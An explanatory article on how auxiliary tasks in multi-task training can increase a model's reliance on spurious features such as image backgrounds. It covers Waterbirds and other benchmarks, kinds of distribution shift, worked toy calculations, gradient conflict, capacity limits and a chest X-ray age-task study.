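# Spurious correlations in multi-objective training, and how auxiliary tasks can hurt domain adaptation

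## What are auxiliary tasks, spurious correlations and domain adaptation?

Multi-task training fits one machine-learning model to several objectives at once. Usually the people building the model care about only one of these, the main task, such as finding tumours or flagging abusive comments. An auxiliary task is any other task they train the model on, alongside the main task or before it, purely to make the model better at the main task. Sometimes what the model learns from the auxiliary task helps. In other cases the model does fine on data like its training data but worse on data from elsewhere.

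### The multi-task loss

A typical multi-task model has a shared encoder and several heads. The encoder turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into a list of numbers called features. Each head is a small set of parameters that turns those features into a prediction for one task. Kulkarni, Dery and colleagues (2023), in *Multitask Learning Can Improve Worst-Group Outcomes*, describe this layout as common in modern multi-task learning. With one auxiliary task, training minimises

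L(θ, h_main, h_aux) = L_main(θ, h_main) + λ · L_aux(θ, h_aux)

Here θ is the set of encoder parameters, and each h is the set of parameters for one head. L_main and L_aux are the average losses (numerical penalties for wrong predictions) on the two tasks, and λ is a weight the developer picks. Each additional task adds another term with its own weight.

The auxiliary task influences the main prediction through the encoder. Each training step moves the encoder against the combined gradient ∇L_main + λ∇L_aux, which changes the features that the main head receives. The auxiliary loss has no direct effect on the main head, because h_main does not appear in it. At λ = 0 the auxiliary task has no effect, and at a very large λ the main task has little effect on the encoder. When the encoder is trained on the auxiliary loss first and the main loss second, as in pre-training, the auxiliary task still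 influences the main prediction through the features.

Researchers usually add auxiliary tasks because they have too few labels for the main task. A hospital might have a hundred thousand scans but expert diagnoses for only two thousand of them, which is little data for training a large encoder. A related task with plentiful labels can help if both tasks need similar features, such as edges and shapes in images. Other auxiliary tasks need no human labels. In one of their experiments, Kulkarni and colleagues add random noise to each input and train the model to reconstruct the original, which serves as the label. Language models can be trained in a similar way, by filling in masked words. These tasks work on any raw data, including data from a place where nobody has labelled anything.

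### Spurious correlations and the Waterbirds case

The standard way to train a model on a single task is empirical risk minimisation, or ERM. Given n training examples with inputs x and labels y, ERM picks the model f with the smallest average loss, (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(x), y). A model that gets the right answers for bad reasons can have the same average loss as one that gets them for good reasons.

The image dataset Waterbirds illustrates the difficulty. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built it for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) by pasting birds cut from photographs onto new backgrounds. The model has to tell waterbirds (such as gulls, pelicans and mallards) from landbirds. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear against an ocean or a lake, and 95% of the landbirds appear against a forest. The remaining 5% of each appear against the other type of background.

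The bird's shape and plumage are core features because their link to the label holds across all the datasets of interest. The background is a spurious feature because its link to the label holds in the training images but can weaken or vanish elsewhere. Whether a feature is spurious therefore depends on how the model will be used. If the model were only ever run on images with the same 95/5 split, the background would be a good clue.

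The label and background together divide the 4,795 training images into four groups: 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 1,057 waterbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. A rule that ignores the bird and predicts "waterbird" whenever it detects water, and "landbird" otherwise, classifies 4,555 images (95%) correctly but misclassifies every image in the two smallest groups.

Real models are seldom that crude, but a milder version of the same failure is just as hard to detect. The figures below are invented, with group proportions roughly matching those in the Waterbirds training set.

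| Group | Images | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 730 | 715 | 98% |
| Landbird on water | 40 | 24 | 60% |
| Waterbird on water | 220 | 207 | 94% |
| Waterbird on land | 10 | 4 | 40% |
| All images | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |

Six errors among the waterbirds on land barely change overall accuracy on a thousand images, which is why there is a second measure, worst-group accuracy. This is the accuracy on whichever group the model handles worst, and here it is 40%. If each bird type were spread evenly over the two backgrounds, with the model and the mix of bird types unchanged, overall accuracy would drop to 76%. If the link were reversed, so that most landbirds appeared on water and most waterbirds on land, it would drop to about 57%.

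Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard image network, with ERM until it fitted the Waterbirds training images essentially perfectly, including those in the small groups. On test images, its accuracy was 97.3% on average (with groups weighted as in the training set) but 60.0% on the worst group. A network can therefore fit the training images from a rare group without learning to classify new images from that group reliably.

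That 60.0% depends on the training set-up. When the same researchers stopped ERM after a single pass through the data, worst-group accuracy was 6.7%, while the average stayed at 93.8%. The ERM baseline of Kulkarni and colleagues, in a different set-up, reached 80.1% on Waterbirds. Because results for nominally the same method vary this much, a difference of a few points between two studies means very little, and comparisons within one study are far more reliable. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) note in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* that Waterbirds also contains known labelling errors, and they keep the uncorrected labels as the standard version.

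Training can favour the background over the bird partly because a spurious feature can be easier to read than a core one. *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) reduces the problem to a simulation. Each example has a label y and a spurious attribute a, both either +1 or −1, and the two agree in 90% of the training data. The model's only inputs are 100 core numbers scattered around y with variance 100, and 100 spurious numbers scattered around a with variance 1.

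The average of the 100 core numbers is centred on y with variance 1, so its sign matches the label about 84% of the time. The average of the spurious numbers recovers a almost without error, and a matches the label 90% of the time. A learner choosing between these two rules by average training accuracy would therefore choose the spurious one. On the groups where a and y disagree, that rule's accuracy would be close to zero, while the core rule's would still be about 84%.

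Three other datasets turn up again and again beside Waterbirds:

- CelebA consists of celebrity faces, with hair colour (blond or not) as the label and gender as the spurious attribute; blond men make up only 1,387 of its 162,770 training images.
- CivilComments consists of online comments that a model must mark as toxic or not, and the spurious attribute is whether a comment mentions any of eight demographic identities, such as female, Muslim or Black.
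- MultiNLI consists of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither, and negation words such as "never" and "nothing" are the spurious sign of a contradiction.

Hill and colleagues point out that two versions of CivilComments are in use, one that merges the identities into a single attribute and one that keeps them separate. The two versions define different groups, so their worst-group accuracies are not interchangeable.

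### Kinds of shift

"The new data are different" can mean several things, and a remedy for one kind of difference may do nothing for another.

A shift in the inputs changes how often each input appears, but not its correct label. For example, more of the photographs of both landbirds and waterbirds might be taken on dim winter afternoons. A shift in the label proportions changes how common each label is. In the Waterbirds training set, 77% of images show landbirds, whereas a camera at an estuary would photograph mostly waterbirds. A shift in the link between attribute and label changes how well the background predicts the bird. This can happen even when the proportions of waterbirds and watery backgrounds stay the same. Relying on a spurious correlation hurts performance under this last kind of shift.

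Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, put the distinctions into one formula. They treat an input x as a set of core features x_core plus attributes a, and use Bayes' theorem to write the probability of a label as a product:

P(y | x) = [P(x_core | y) / P(x_core)] × [P(a | y, x_core) / P(a | x_core)] × P(y)

They assume that the first factor, the evidence from the core features, is the same in training and testing. The second factor measures how much the attribute adds once the core features are known, and a spurious correlation inflates it in training. The third factor is the label proportion.

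In the Waterbirds training set, 23% of images show a waterbird. The share rises to 85% among images with a water background and falls to under 2% among those with a land background. Sagawa and colleagues spread each type of bird evenly over both backgrounds in the test set, so the background there doesn't help predict the label. A model that still uses the background as it did in training makes mistakes on exactly the images where the bird and background don't match.

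The framework of Yang and colleagues has no general category for input shift. The closest are attribute imbalance, where some attribute values are rare in training but common in testing, and the case where a value is missing from training. Real datasets mix the framework's categories. Yang and colleagues classify Waterbirds, for example, as combining a spurious correlation with attribute imbalance and label imbalance.

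They also measured the link between attribute and label in four standard benchmarks. On Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association), the link is 0.87 in Waterbirds, 0.31 in CelebA, 0.25 in MultiNLI and 0.19 in CivilComments. They list only Waterbirds and CelebA as spurious-correlation shifts, and classify the two text datasets under imbalance. Other researchers, including Hill and colleagues, routinely use all four as tests of spurious correlation. The disagreement is mostly over where to draw a line on a continuous scale, but it matters in practice because Waterbirds is an artificial extreme. A method that works there has been tested against a far stronger link than the other three datasets contain.

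### Domain adaptation and domain generalisation

A domain is a source of data with its own distribution, such as a hospital, a country or a camera. The source domain supplies the labelled training data, and the target domain is where the model has to work. The two main research problems here differ in whether the developer has any data from the target domain.

In domain adaptation, the developer has some data from the target domain during training. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) describes the usual setup as labelled data from one or more source domains plus unlabelled data from the target. In domain generalisation, the developer has no target data during training, and can only look for patterns that hold across several source domains and hope that they also hold in the target. For example, a team with labelled tissue slides from four hospitals has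 an adaptation problem if it also has unlabelled slides from a fifth, target hospital, and a generalisation problem if it doesn't.

Auxiliary tasks can help with adaptation because some of them don't need labels. The main loss does, so it can be computed only on the source data. A reconstruction loss can also be computed on the target data, and it may lead the shared encoder to learn features that suit the target. However, λ is hard to choose. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz stress that in domain generalisation, selecting a model is hard without a validation set that resembles the test data. Adaptation has much the same problem when the target data have no labels, because a developer can see the auxiliary loss fall on the target domain but can't tell whether main-task accuracy there is rising or falling.

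Waterbirds fits neither problem exactly, because all four of its groups occur in the training set and only their proportions change at test time. In *WILDS*, a collection of ten datasets with realistic shifts, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) call this subpopulation shift and distinguish it from domain generalisation, where the test domains are absent from training. They also warn that robustness to synthetic shifts, such as swapped backgrounds, may not carry over to the shifts that occur in real use. Results on bird backgrounds are therefore good evidence about how a model comes to depend on a spurious feature, but weaker evidence about how it will perform at a fifth hospital, where the scanner, the patients and the share of tumours may all differ at once.

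### The puzzle

Adding an auxiliary task can lower accuracy on the main task, an effect known as negative transfer, and the drop may appear only on new data. This can happen even though the auxiliary task brings in more labels or more data and the multi-task loss lets the main head give a useless feature a weight of zero.

*Improving Multi-Task Generalization via Regularizing Spurious Correlation* (2022) describes a toy model with two tasks, whose yes-or-no labels agree with a probability that can change from one dataset to the next. When the labels usually agree, features that predict the second label also help predict the first, but they stop helping once the agreement breaks down. However, the labels would be correlated in the training data even if no model were trained on the second task. If the second objective only adds information, why would training on it make the model worse at the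 first task on new data?

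## Why would a second task make a model use irrelevant features?

*Improving Multi-Task Generalization via Regularizing Spurious Correlation*, by Ziniu Hu, Zhe Zhao and colleagues, argues that the shared encoder has to carry the features of every task, so the main head receives some that are irrelevant to it. The paper also argues that if the two tasks' labels correlate in the training data, some of those irrelevant features will help predict the main label there.

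### Cows and pastures

Hu and colleagues illustrate this with a model that learns to recognise cows and scenes together. Suppose cow recognition is the main task and scene recognition (pasture, beach, street) is the auxiliary task. The scene head needs features that describe the background, so the encoder has to represent grass, sand and sky as well as the shapes of animals. The cow head therefore receives many background features that have nothing to do with what makes an animal a cow. An encoder that served only the cow head could leave them out.

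These extra features would do little harm if the cow head gave them no weight. But most cows in the training photographs are in pastures, so the labels "cow" and "pasture" tend to occur together. Neither label causes the other; the correlation comes from where farmers keep cows and how people collect photographs. Hu and colleagues call this kind of hidden common cause a label-label confounder. The correlation it creates between two tasks' labels can differ in strength between datasets. Grass is therefore a good clue to "cow" in the training photographs but a bad one when the cows are on a beach. *Generative multitask learning mitigates target-causing confounding* (2022) describes much the same problem, in which links between prediction targets are useful on familiar data but not on data from another distribution.

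In single-task training, by contrast, Hu and colleagues trace spurious correlations mainly to a feature-label confounder, a hidden cause that links an irrelevant feature directly to the label.

In Hu and colleagues' toy model, the labels Ya and Yb are each equally likely to be +1 or −1, and they agree with probability m. Each task has its own features, Fa and Fb, which depend only on that task's label. The Bayes-optimal classifier for a task is the one with the lowest possible error on the training distribution. Hu and colleagues prove in Proposition 1 that if the shared representation contains both Fa and Fb, and m is not 0.5, each task's Bayes-optimal classifier gives non-zero weight to the other task's features.

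### A worked example

The size of the effect is easy to calculate when each task's feature is a single number. The numbers here are illustrative and don't come from the paper. Let Fa be Ya plus normal noise with mean 0 and variance 1, and let Fb be Yb plus independent noise with the same distribution. In the cow example, Fa could measure how cow-like the animal looks, and Fb how much the background looks like a pasture.

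The best prediction of Ya is the sign of its log-odds, the logarithm of P(Ya = +1) / P(Ya = −1) given both features. Because the two values of Ya are equally common and the features are independent once Ya is known, the log-odds are, by Bayes' rule, a sum of two terms, one per feature.

The normal density of Fa is proportional to e^(−(Fa−1)²/2) if Ya = +1 and to e^(−(Fa+1)²/2) if Ya = −1. The logarithm of the ratio of the first density to the second is 2Fa.

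Fb takes one more step, because it depends on Ya only through Yb. If Ya = +1, then Yb is +1 with probability m and −1 with probability 1 − m, so the density of Fb is a mixture of two normal curves. After cancelling the factors common to both, the mixture is m·e^Fb + (1−m)·e^(−Fb). If Ya = −1, m and 1 − m swap places. The full result is

log-odds of Ya = 2Fa + ln[ (m·e^Fb + (1−m)·e^(−Fb)) / ((1−m)·e^Fb + m·e^(−Fb)) ]

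Suppose m = 0.9 and a photograph has Fa = 0.5 and Fb = −2, as a slightly blurred cow on a beach might. The first term is +1.0, which alone would give a 73% probability of a cow. The second term is about −2.05, so the total is about −1.05. The probability falls to 26%, and the prediction changes to "no cow".

At m = 0.5 the top and bottom of the fraction are equal, so the second term is zero for every value of Fb. At m = 0.1 the second term has the same size as at m = 0.9 but the opposite sign. The photograph above would then have log-odds of about +3.05, or a 95% probability of a cow, but a model that learned its weights at m = 0.9 would still predict "no cow".

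The second term does have a ceiling. However extreme Fb is, the term can't exceed ln(m/(1−m)) in size, which is about 2.2 at m = 0.9. So the background can only overturn the prediction when Fa lies between −1.1 and +1.1, where the animal itself is fairly ambiguous. With this much noise, that happens often enough to matter:

| Share of examples on which the labels agree | Accuracy using Fa alone | Accuracy using both features, with weights learned at m = 0.9 |
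|---|---|---|
| 90% (as in training) | 84% | 89% |
| 50% | 84% | 78% |
| 10% | 84% | 68% |

A model that uses the background gains about five points on data like the training data. It loses about six points if the link between the labels disappears and about sixteen if the link reverses.

### The best predictor is the same without the second task

This argument has a gap because no step depends on training a model to predict Yb. The derivation used only Bayes' rule and two properties of the data, the distribution of the features and the value of m. The proof of Proposition 1 in Hu and colleagues' appendix derives P(Ya | Fa, Fb) in the same way.

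Suppose training had unlimited data, a very large encoder and an optimiser that always finds the minimum. Under log loss, the standard penalty for predicted probabilities, a single-task model would learn the true probability of Ya given the whole input, which means 2Fa plus the same second term. A large enough encoder lets each head reach its own minimum whatever the weight λ on the auxiliary loss, so a multi-task model would learn the same thing and misclassify the cow on the beach with equal confidence.

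So Proposition 1 explains why a model would use the background, but it doesn't explain why a multi-task model would use it more than a single-task one. A developer deciding whether to add a task needs that comparison. *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlation in Multi-Task Learning*, a 2025 conference paper, still makes the stronger claim in its abstract, which says that knowledge sharing makes each task's predictor more likely to rely on spurious features.

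Hu and colleagues base the comparison on the assumption that the single-task data contain no feature-label confounder. If that were true, a single-task encoder could drop the background features without performing worse, and only the multi-task model would be exposed to them. But the assumption is hard to reconcile with the toy model, where the confounder links Ya to Yb and Yb determines Fb apart from noise, so Fb correlates with Ya. At m = 0.9 that correlation is 0.57, whether or not the dataset records Yb.

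The assumption makes more sense if the second task brings its own data. A team might start with photographs of cows in all sorts of places, then add a scene-recognition collection whose cows are nearly all in pastures. Grass predicts "cow" in the merged collection although it didn't in the original, so the best predictor changes. However, the new photographs cause this change, and a single-task model trained on all the cow labels in the merged collection would change in the same way.

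### What a second task can still change

Any extra reliance on Fb has to come from one of the ways real training falls short of the ideal: what the encoder retains, finite data, limited capacity or which solution the optimiser finds.

When the two labels are unrelated, a single-task encoder can drop the background features without losing accuracy, but a multi-task encoder has to keep them because the scene head uses them. The main head then has to learn to ignore those features from a limited number of labels, and it will get this slightly wrong. In linear regression with n examples, each useless input adds about σ²/n to the expected squared error, where σ² is the variance of the label noise. So 500 useless inputs add about a quarter of σ² with 2,000 labels, but only half a percent of σ² with 100,000.

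Hu and colleagues also argue in their appendix that a finite training set can produce non-zero weights on the other task's features even at m = 0.5. This is plausible because two unrelated yes-or-no labels agree on about 50 of 100 examples, give or take five, so a small sample nearly always contains some accidental correlation for the head to fit.

When the labels do correlate, the auxiliary task can also teach the encoder a feature that it couldn't learn from the main labels because there were too few. Suppose there are 2,000 cow labels and 100,000 scene labels. An encoder trained only on the cow labels may never develop a reliable pasture detector, even though the ideal model would use one. Training on scene recognition as well gives the encoder that detector, and the cow head only has to learn a weight for it. If this is the main way auxiliary tasks increase reliance on spurious features,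 the increase should be largest when main-task labels are scarce and the spurious feature is hard to extract. It should be small on a dataset like Waterbirds, where single-task networks already learn to use the backgrounds.

The optimiser matters because a large network can usually fit its training data in many ways, and the training method affects which one it learns. *Inductive biases of multi-task learning and finetuning* (2023) analyses this in two simple kinds of network. Multi-task training favours solutions that reuse features across tasks and solutions that use few features overall, with a direct trade-off between the two biases. Pre-training on the auxiliary task and then fine-tuning on the main one also favours reuse, and in some conditions it makes the network rely on a small subset of the features from pre-training.

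A calculation with one feature shows how such a preference can arise. Let the feature's effect on a task be the product of a weight u in the shared encoder and a weight v in that task's head, and let training penalise the sum of the squared weights. For a single task, an effect of 0.1 adds at least 0.2 to the penalty, because that is the smallest possible value of u² + v² when uv = 0.1. Now suppose an auxiliary task already uses the feature with an effect of 1. The shared weight u is already large, so adding an effect of 0.1 on the main task raises the total penalty by only about 0.01, roughly a twentieth of the single-task amount. The calculation is the same whether the feature detects pasture or describes the animal. The objection about unlimited data doesn't apply, because the calculation concerns the choice among solutions that fit a finite training set.

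These routes make Hu and colleagues' conclusion plausible but conditional. A second task can increase a model's reliance on a spurious feature, but how much depends on the number of labels, the size of the encoder and how easy the feature is to learn without the second task. In some cases the increase could be close to zero.

### Conflicting gradients

Conflicting gradients and limited capacity are two other explanations of negative transfer. Both suggest that a multi-task model should do badly on its own training data, whereas a model that relies on a spurious feature can still have an excellent training loss. Hu and colleagues compared single-task and multi-task models and found nearly equal training accuracy, which is hard to explain if the second task simply interfered with learning the first.

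*Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (2020) popularised the idea that tasks interfere by pulling the shared parameters in different directions. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) describes conflict as a negative inner product between one task's gradient and the average gradient over all tasks, which means that a small step against the average gradient raises that task's loss. For example, if the main gradient is (1, 0) and the auxiliary gradient is (−2, 1), their average is (−0.5, 0.5). Its inner product with the main gradient is −0.5, so a small step against it raises the main task's loss. Gradient surgery removes from each gradient the part that opposes the other, which leaves (0.2, 0.4) and (0, 1). Their average is (0.1, 0.7), and a small step against it lowers both losses.

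Mueller, Dredze and Andrews (2024), in *Can Optimization Trajectories Explain Multi-Task Transfer?*, tested whether conflict of this kind accounts for negative transfer. In one experiment they split Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, in half. They trained classifiers on one half alone, with the other half as an auxiliary task, and with the other half's labels shuffled. The correctly labelled auxiliary task improved test accuracy and the shuffled one reduced it. These differences remained when they compared the models at equal training loss. The differences had appeared early in training, when the loss was still more than a thousand times its final value.

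Similar gaps appeared in four other settings, covering faces, street scenes, everyday objects and text. The multi-task runs generally finished with a higher training loss, as expected if the tasks interfere, but that can't explain a gap between models with the same training loss.

Mueller and colleagues also took three target tasks from the image dataset CIFAR-100 and varied the auxiliary tasks trained alongside them. More conflict was associated with worse behaviour during optimisation but had almost no correlation with test accuracy. For classifying fish, the set of auxiliary tasks with the most conflict gave the best test accuracy.

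This is good evidence against using gradient conflict to predict which tasks will harm each other. It doesn't test the label-label confounder, because all the test data came from the same distribution as the training data. The result with shuffled labels is still suggestive. Random labels have no real correlation with the main label, so a confounder can't explain the damage, but the encoder still has to represent the features needed to fit them.

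Conflict may also be less common than the vision experiments suggest. According to *PiKE* (2025), a paper on mixing tasks in large-scale training, conflicts are frequent in vision models and small language models but rare in large language models, where the gradients of different tasks are mostly aligned or nearly orthogonal.

Tasks whose gradients don't conflict can still lead a model to use spurious features. In the worked example, two linear predictors, one per label, that start with zero weights and use squared loss take their first steps along (1, 2m−1) and (2m−1, 1). At m = 0.9, these directions are nearly the same, with a cosine of 0.98. Khan (2026), in *Capacity and Redundancy Trade-offs in Multi-Task Learning*, proves more generally that for normally distributed data with suitably rescaled inputs, the gradients of two tasks agree at the start of training if and only if their labels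 correlate positively. Gradient surgery changes only conflicting gradients, so it would have nothing to correct when cows and pastures are most strongly linked.

### Limited capacity

According to the capacity explanation, tasks compete for space in a shared encoder because it can carry only so much information. *Understanding and Improving Information Transfer in Multi-Task Learning* (2020) lists the size of the shared module as one of three influences on transfer between tasks, along with how well their input data align and how the training weights them. If the shared module is very large, it can memorise each task separately. Interference and useful transfer then both vanish, and the training loss can reach zero, according to the summary of this finding in *Surround-View Cameras based Holistic Visual Perception for Automated Driving* (2022). Hu and colleagues, however, point to over-parameterised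 models that fit their training data well but still generalise worse than single-task ones. The two claims are compatible, because training may not find separate solutions even when the model has room for them.

Khan gives the capacity argument a precise form. Let Z be the shared representation and C the number of bits of information it can hold about the input. For tasks with labels Y1 to YT,

I(Z; Y1) + … + I(Z; YT) ≤ C + TC(Y1, …, YT)

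Each I(Z; Yt) is the number of bits of information the representation contains about one label. TC, the total correlation, is the sum of the labels' separate entropies minus their joint entropy. It measures the redundancy among the labels and is zero when they are independent. With C = 2 bits and four independent yes-or-no labels, the representation can provide at most half a bit per task on average. The expected log loss on a task is at least the label's entropy minus I(Z; Yt), so some task must have a substantial loss even on familiar data.

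Correlated labels relax the limit, because the same bits can serve more than one task. In the worked example, m = 0.9 adds 0.53 bits of total correlation to the right-hand side. By this reasoning, strongly related tasks should share an encoder. But total correlation is also 0.53 bits at m = 0.1, because it measures the strength of the link between labels, not its direction. A developer who found high total correlation in the training data still wouldn't know whether the link would hold in another dataset.

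Limited capacity and a label-label confounder can also combine to hurt accuracy when the correlation between labels changes, while barely lowering training accuracy. Suppose the encoder in the worked example is linear and can pass only one number to the heads, and that training uses squared loss with equal weight on both tasks. At m = 0.9, the best number for predicting Ya alone is proportional to Fa + 0.59Fb. For predicting both labels, it is proportional to Fa + Fb because the tasks have equal weight. Main-task accuracy on the training distribution is 88.7% for the single-task version and 87.9% for the multi-task version. On a dataset where the labels agree only 10% of the time, it falls to 67% and 54%, respectively.

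## Does adding tasks or datasets measurably increase reliance on spurious features?

In *Improving Multi-Task Generalization via Regularizing Spurious Correlation*, Hu and colleagues tested their argument by training the same kind of network on one task and on two, then measuring how much its predictions depended on features that belonged only to the other task. This requires knowing which features belong to which task, and nobody knows that for ordinary photographs, so they built two artificial datasets.

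### A test on artificial data

The first dataset, Multi-SEM, follows the toy model from the previous section, and the share of agreeing labels differs between its training and test sets.

In the second, Multi-MNIST, each image shows two handwritten digits side by side, and the two tasks are to name the left digit and to name the right one. The pairs of digits in the test set never occur in the training set. For example, if no training image has a 3 on the left and a 7 on the right, a model can learn that a 7 on the right rules out a 3 on the left, and this rule will mislead it if that pair appears in the test set. Every test image shows a pair that such a rule would exclude, so the test is harsher than one in which the link between the labels merely disappears.

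Hu and colleagues use a spurious score to measure how much a model relies on features irrelevant to the task. For each example, they compute the gradient of the model's output for the correct label with respect to each feature, which is the rate at which the output changes with that feature. They add up the absolute values over all the examples. The spurious score is the share of this total that comes from the irrelevant features. A model that ignores the other digit scores 0, and one that is equally sensitive to both digits scores 0.5.

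| | Multi-SEM, one task | Multi-SEM, two tasks | Multi-MNIST, one task | Multi-MNIST, two tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training accuracy | 0.931 | 0.936 | 0.981 | 0.987 |
| Held-out accuracy | 0.906 | 0.882 | 0.874 | 0.846 |
| Spurious score | 0.128 | 0.246 | 0.261 | 0.328 |

Adding the second task lowered held-out accuracy by 2.4 points on Multi-SEM and 2.8 points on Multi-MNIST. The spurious score nearly doubled on Multi-SEM and rose by about a quarter on Multi-MNIST. Training accuracy was nearly the same with and without the second task.

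The single-task scores are well above zero, though. When a network is trained only to name one digit, about a quarter of its measured sensitivity is still to the other digit. The second task therefore increased a reliance that already existed, which fits the earlier point that the labels are linked in the data whether or not a model has a second head.

The accuracy gap on Multi-MNIST is also uncertain. Hu and colleagues report error bars of 0.015 to 0.019 for each digit, and the single-task and two-task ranges overlap slightly. If the error bars are standard deviations over a few training runs, part of the gap could be due to chance.

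An appendix extends the comparison to as many as eight tasks:

| Number of tasks in the data | Held-out accuracy, single-task | Held-out accuracy, multi-task | Spurious score, single-task | Spurious score, multi-task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.874 | 0.846 | 0.261 | 0.328 |
| 4 | 0.848 | 0.824 | 0.314 | 0.391 |
| 6 | 0.827 | 0.785 | 0.385 | 0.475 |
| 8 | 0.797 | 0.719 | 0.435 | 0.594 |

The paper labels these results Multi-SEM, but the numbers for two tasks are the same as the Multi-MNIST numbers in the main comparison, so it isn't clear which dataset the results come from.

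The multi-task columns alone overstate the harm from adding objectives, because the single-task models, which never train on the extra objectives, also get worse. Between two tasks and eight, accuracy falls by 12.7 points for the multi-task models and 7.7 points for the single-task models, so about three-fifths of the fall happens without any multi-task training. The single-task models probably get worse because each new task also adds input features that are irrelevant to every other task.

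The growing share of irrelevant input also inflates the spurious score. If every task contributes the same number of features, that share rises from 50% with two tasks to 87.5% with eight. Dividing each score by the share gives 0.66 with two tasks and 0.68 with eight for the multi-task models, and 0.52 and 0.50 for the single-task models, with lower values at the task counts in between. The accuracy gap between the two kinds of model is better evidence against the extra objectives, because it widens from 2.8 points to 7.8.

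### What the gradient score can show

The cow example from the previous section helps interpret these scores. The best predictor in that example had log-odds of 2Fa plus a term that depended on the pasture feature Fb. The gradient of the log-odds with respect to Fa is always 2. When the labels agree 90% of the time, the gradient with respect to Fb averages about 0.94 over the training data. The best predictor's spurious score, computed on the log-odds, is therefore 0.94/2.94, or about 0.32.

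Suppose someone records the pasture feature in units that make its values ten times larger. An equivalent model makes the same predictions, but its gradient with respect to that feature is ten times smaller, so the score falls to about 0.04. Scores are therefore comparable between two models that use the same inputs, which is how Hu and colleagues mainly use them. They aren't comparable between datasets, and there is no score above which a model becomes unsafe.

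A gradient also describes only the effect of small changes. In the photograph of the cow on the beach, the background caused the wrong prediction, but the gradient with respect to Fb is only about 0.28 because the second term is already close to its limit. The score therefore understates the background's effect on that prediction.

The score is also ambiguous because it uses absolute values. It rises whether a model has learned the link between the labels or has fitted random noise in the other task's features, with some weights too high and others too low. Hu and colleagues' theory predicts both effects. Repeating the comparison on data with independent labels would distinguish the two effects, because any remaining difference between single-task and multi-task scores would have to come from noise.

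A more direct test would change the spurious feature and measure how the prediction changes. On Multi-MNIST, one could keep the left digit, replace the right one and count how often the model changes its answer for the left. Held-out accuracy partly tests this, since the test images contain new combinations of digits. The lower accuracy and the higher score therefore support each other on these two datasets, though neither would be convincing alone.

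### Single-task and multi-task training on five benchmarks

The same paper also compares single-task and multi-task training on five benchmarks. Each figure in the table is the relative change averaged over the tasks, and a positive figure means that single-task training did better than plain multi-task training.

| Benchmark | Tasks | What is new in the test set | Single-task relative to multi-task |
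|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-MNIST | Naming two digits | Pairs of digits | +3.3% |
| MovieLens | Predicting film ratings in 18 genres | Later ratings | +0.2% |
| Taskonomy | Eight tasks on indoor images | Buildings | −2.5% |
| CityScape | Labelling and depth estimation in street scenes | Cities | −2.4% |
| NYUv2 | Labelling, depth and surface angles in indoor scenes | Types of scene | −12.2% |

The first row adds no new evidence. It is based on average accuracies of 0.874 and 0.846, the same as in the synthetic test, and the digit data is also artificially constructed.

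The second row is doubtful. The detailed results slightly favor multi-task training, with a mean squared error of 0.892 against 0.894 for single-task training. But the summary percentages for all the methods are consistent with the detailed results only if those two figures were swapped. Either way, the difference is well within the error bars of 0.005 to 0.006.

So single-task training has no clear advantage on any of the four real datasets, and it does worse on three of them. The Taskonomy result is an average, and single-task training did better on three of the eight tasks (surface angles, the edges where one object hides another, and 3D keypoints). Most of the large gap on NYUv2 comes from labelling, where the single-task model scored 13.27 and the multi-task model 17.64. NYUv2 has only 1,449 images, and an extra task can help most when labels are scarce.

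These results don't refute the synthetic ones, because nobody knows how much the correlations between labels changed from one building or city to the next. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that existing multi-task datasets don't come with known changes of this kind. Extra tasks may have increased reliance on spurious features but improved the encoder in other ways that outweighed the harm. Still, extra tasks usually didn't hurt performance on new buildings or cities in these experiments. The wider evidence is also mixed. *MTL-MHOL* (2026), a paper on predicting online conversions, cites a review in which 20 of 34 studies report gains over single-task models and the rest report mixed or inconsistent results.

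The closest to direct evidence on real data is a case study of MovieLens. One module of the multi-task network contributed to predictions for children's films in the training data but made them worse on the later validation data. The module responded most strongly to film-title words that included "club" and "die". Hu and colleagues suggest that "club" appears in some children's titles and often occurs alongside "die" in the titles of crime and war films. This is a plausible case of predictions for one task relying on another task's features, but the case study doesn't compare the module with a single-task model.

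### An auxiliary age task on chest X-rays

*Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing* (Brown, Tomasev and colleagues, 2022) varied the strength of an auxiliary task in models trained on real chest X-rays. The main task was to detect effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, and a second head predicted the patient's age. The team trained 125 models, five at each of 25 settings for how strongly the age head's gradient affected the shared encoder. Positive settings give ordinary multi-task training, zero gives single-task training, and negative settings remove age information from the encoder.

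The single-task encoders already contained some information about age. When they were frozen and a new head was trained to predict age from their features, the average error was 11.9 years, compared with 6.4 for a network trained specifically to predict age and 13.6 for always guessing the average age. Adding more age information had no noticeable effect on how well the models detected effusion.

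Brown and colleagues then measured fairness by how much a model's error rates varied with the patient's age. In the original data, patients with effusion were on average only three years older than the others, and models that encoded more age information were slightly less fair (a rank correlation of 0.22). When the researchers removed images to widen the gap to 11 years, the correlation rose to 0.67. When they balanced the ages, the correlation was no longer statistically significant.

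Performance also varied more with age in the biased data when the encoders contained similar amounts of age information. Among models whose age error was between 8.5 and 9.5 years, performance varied by about 47% per decade of age with the biased data and 1.6% with the balanced data. A feature's presence in the encoder therefore doesn't mean that the main head uses it to make worse predictions. This limits the argument that a shared encoder is dangerous because it carries every task's features, since the harm depends heavily on the link between the labels.

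A strong correlation between a feature and the label doesn't always make a model rely on that feature. In the data for a skin-disease model, acne patients were on average 18.6 years younger than other patients. The model's encoder contained a lot of age information, and its performance was uneven across ages, but varying that information did not significantly change fairness.

Much of the variation in these experiments came from removing age information, so they are better evidence about the benefits of removing it than about the harm from adding an ordinary auxiliary task. They also measure differences between age groups rather than accuracy at another hospital.

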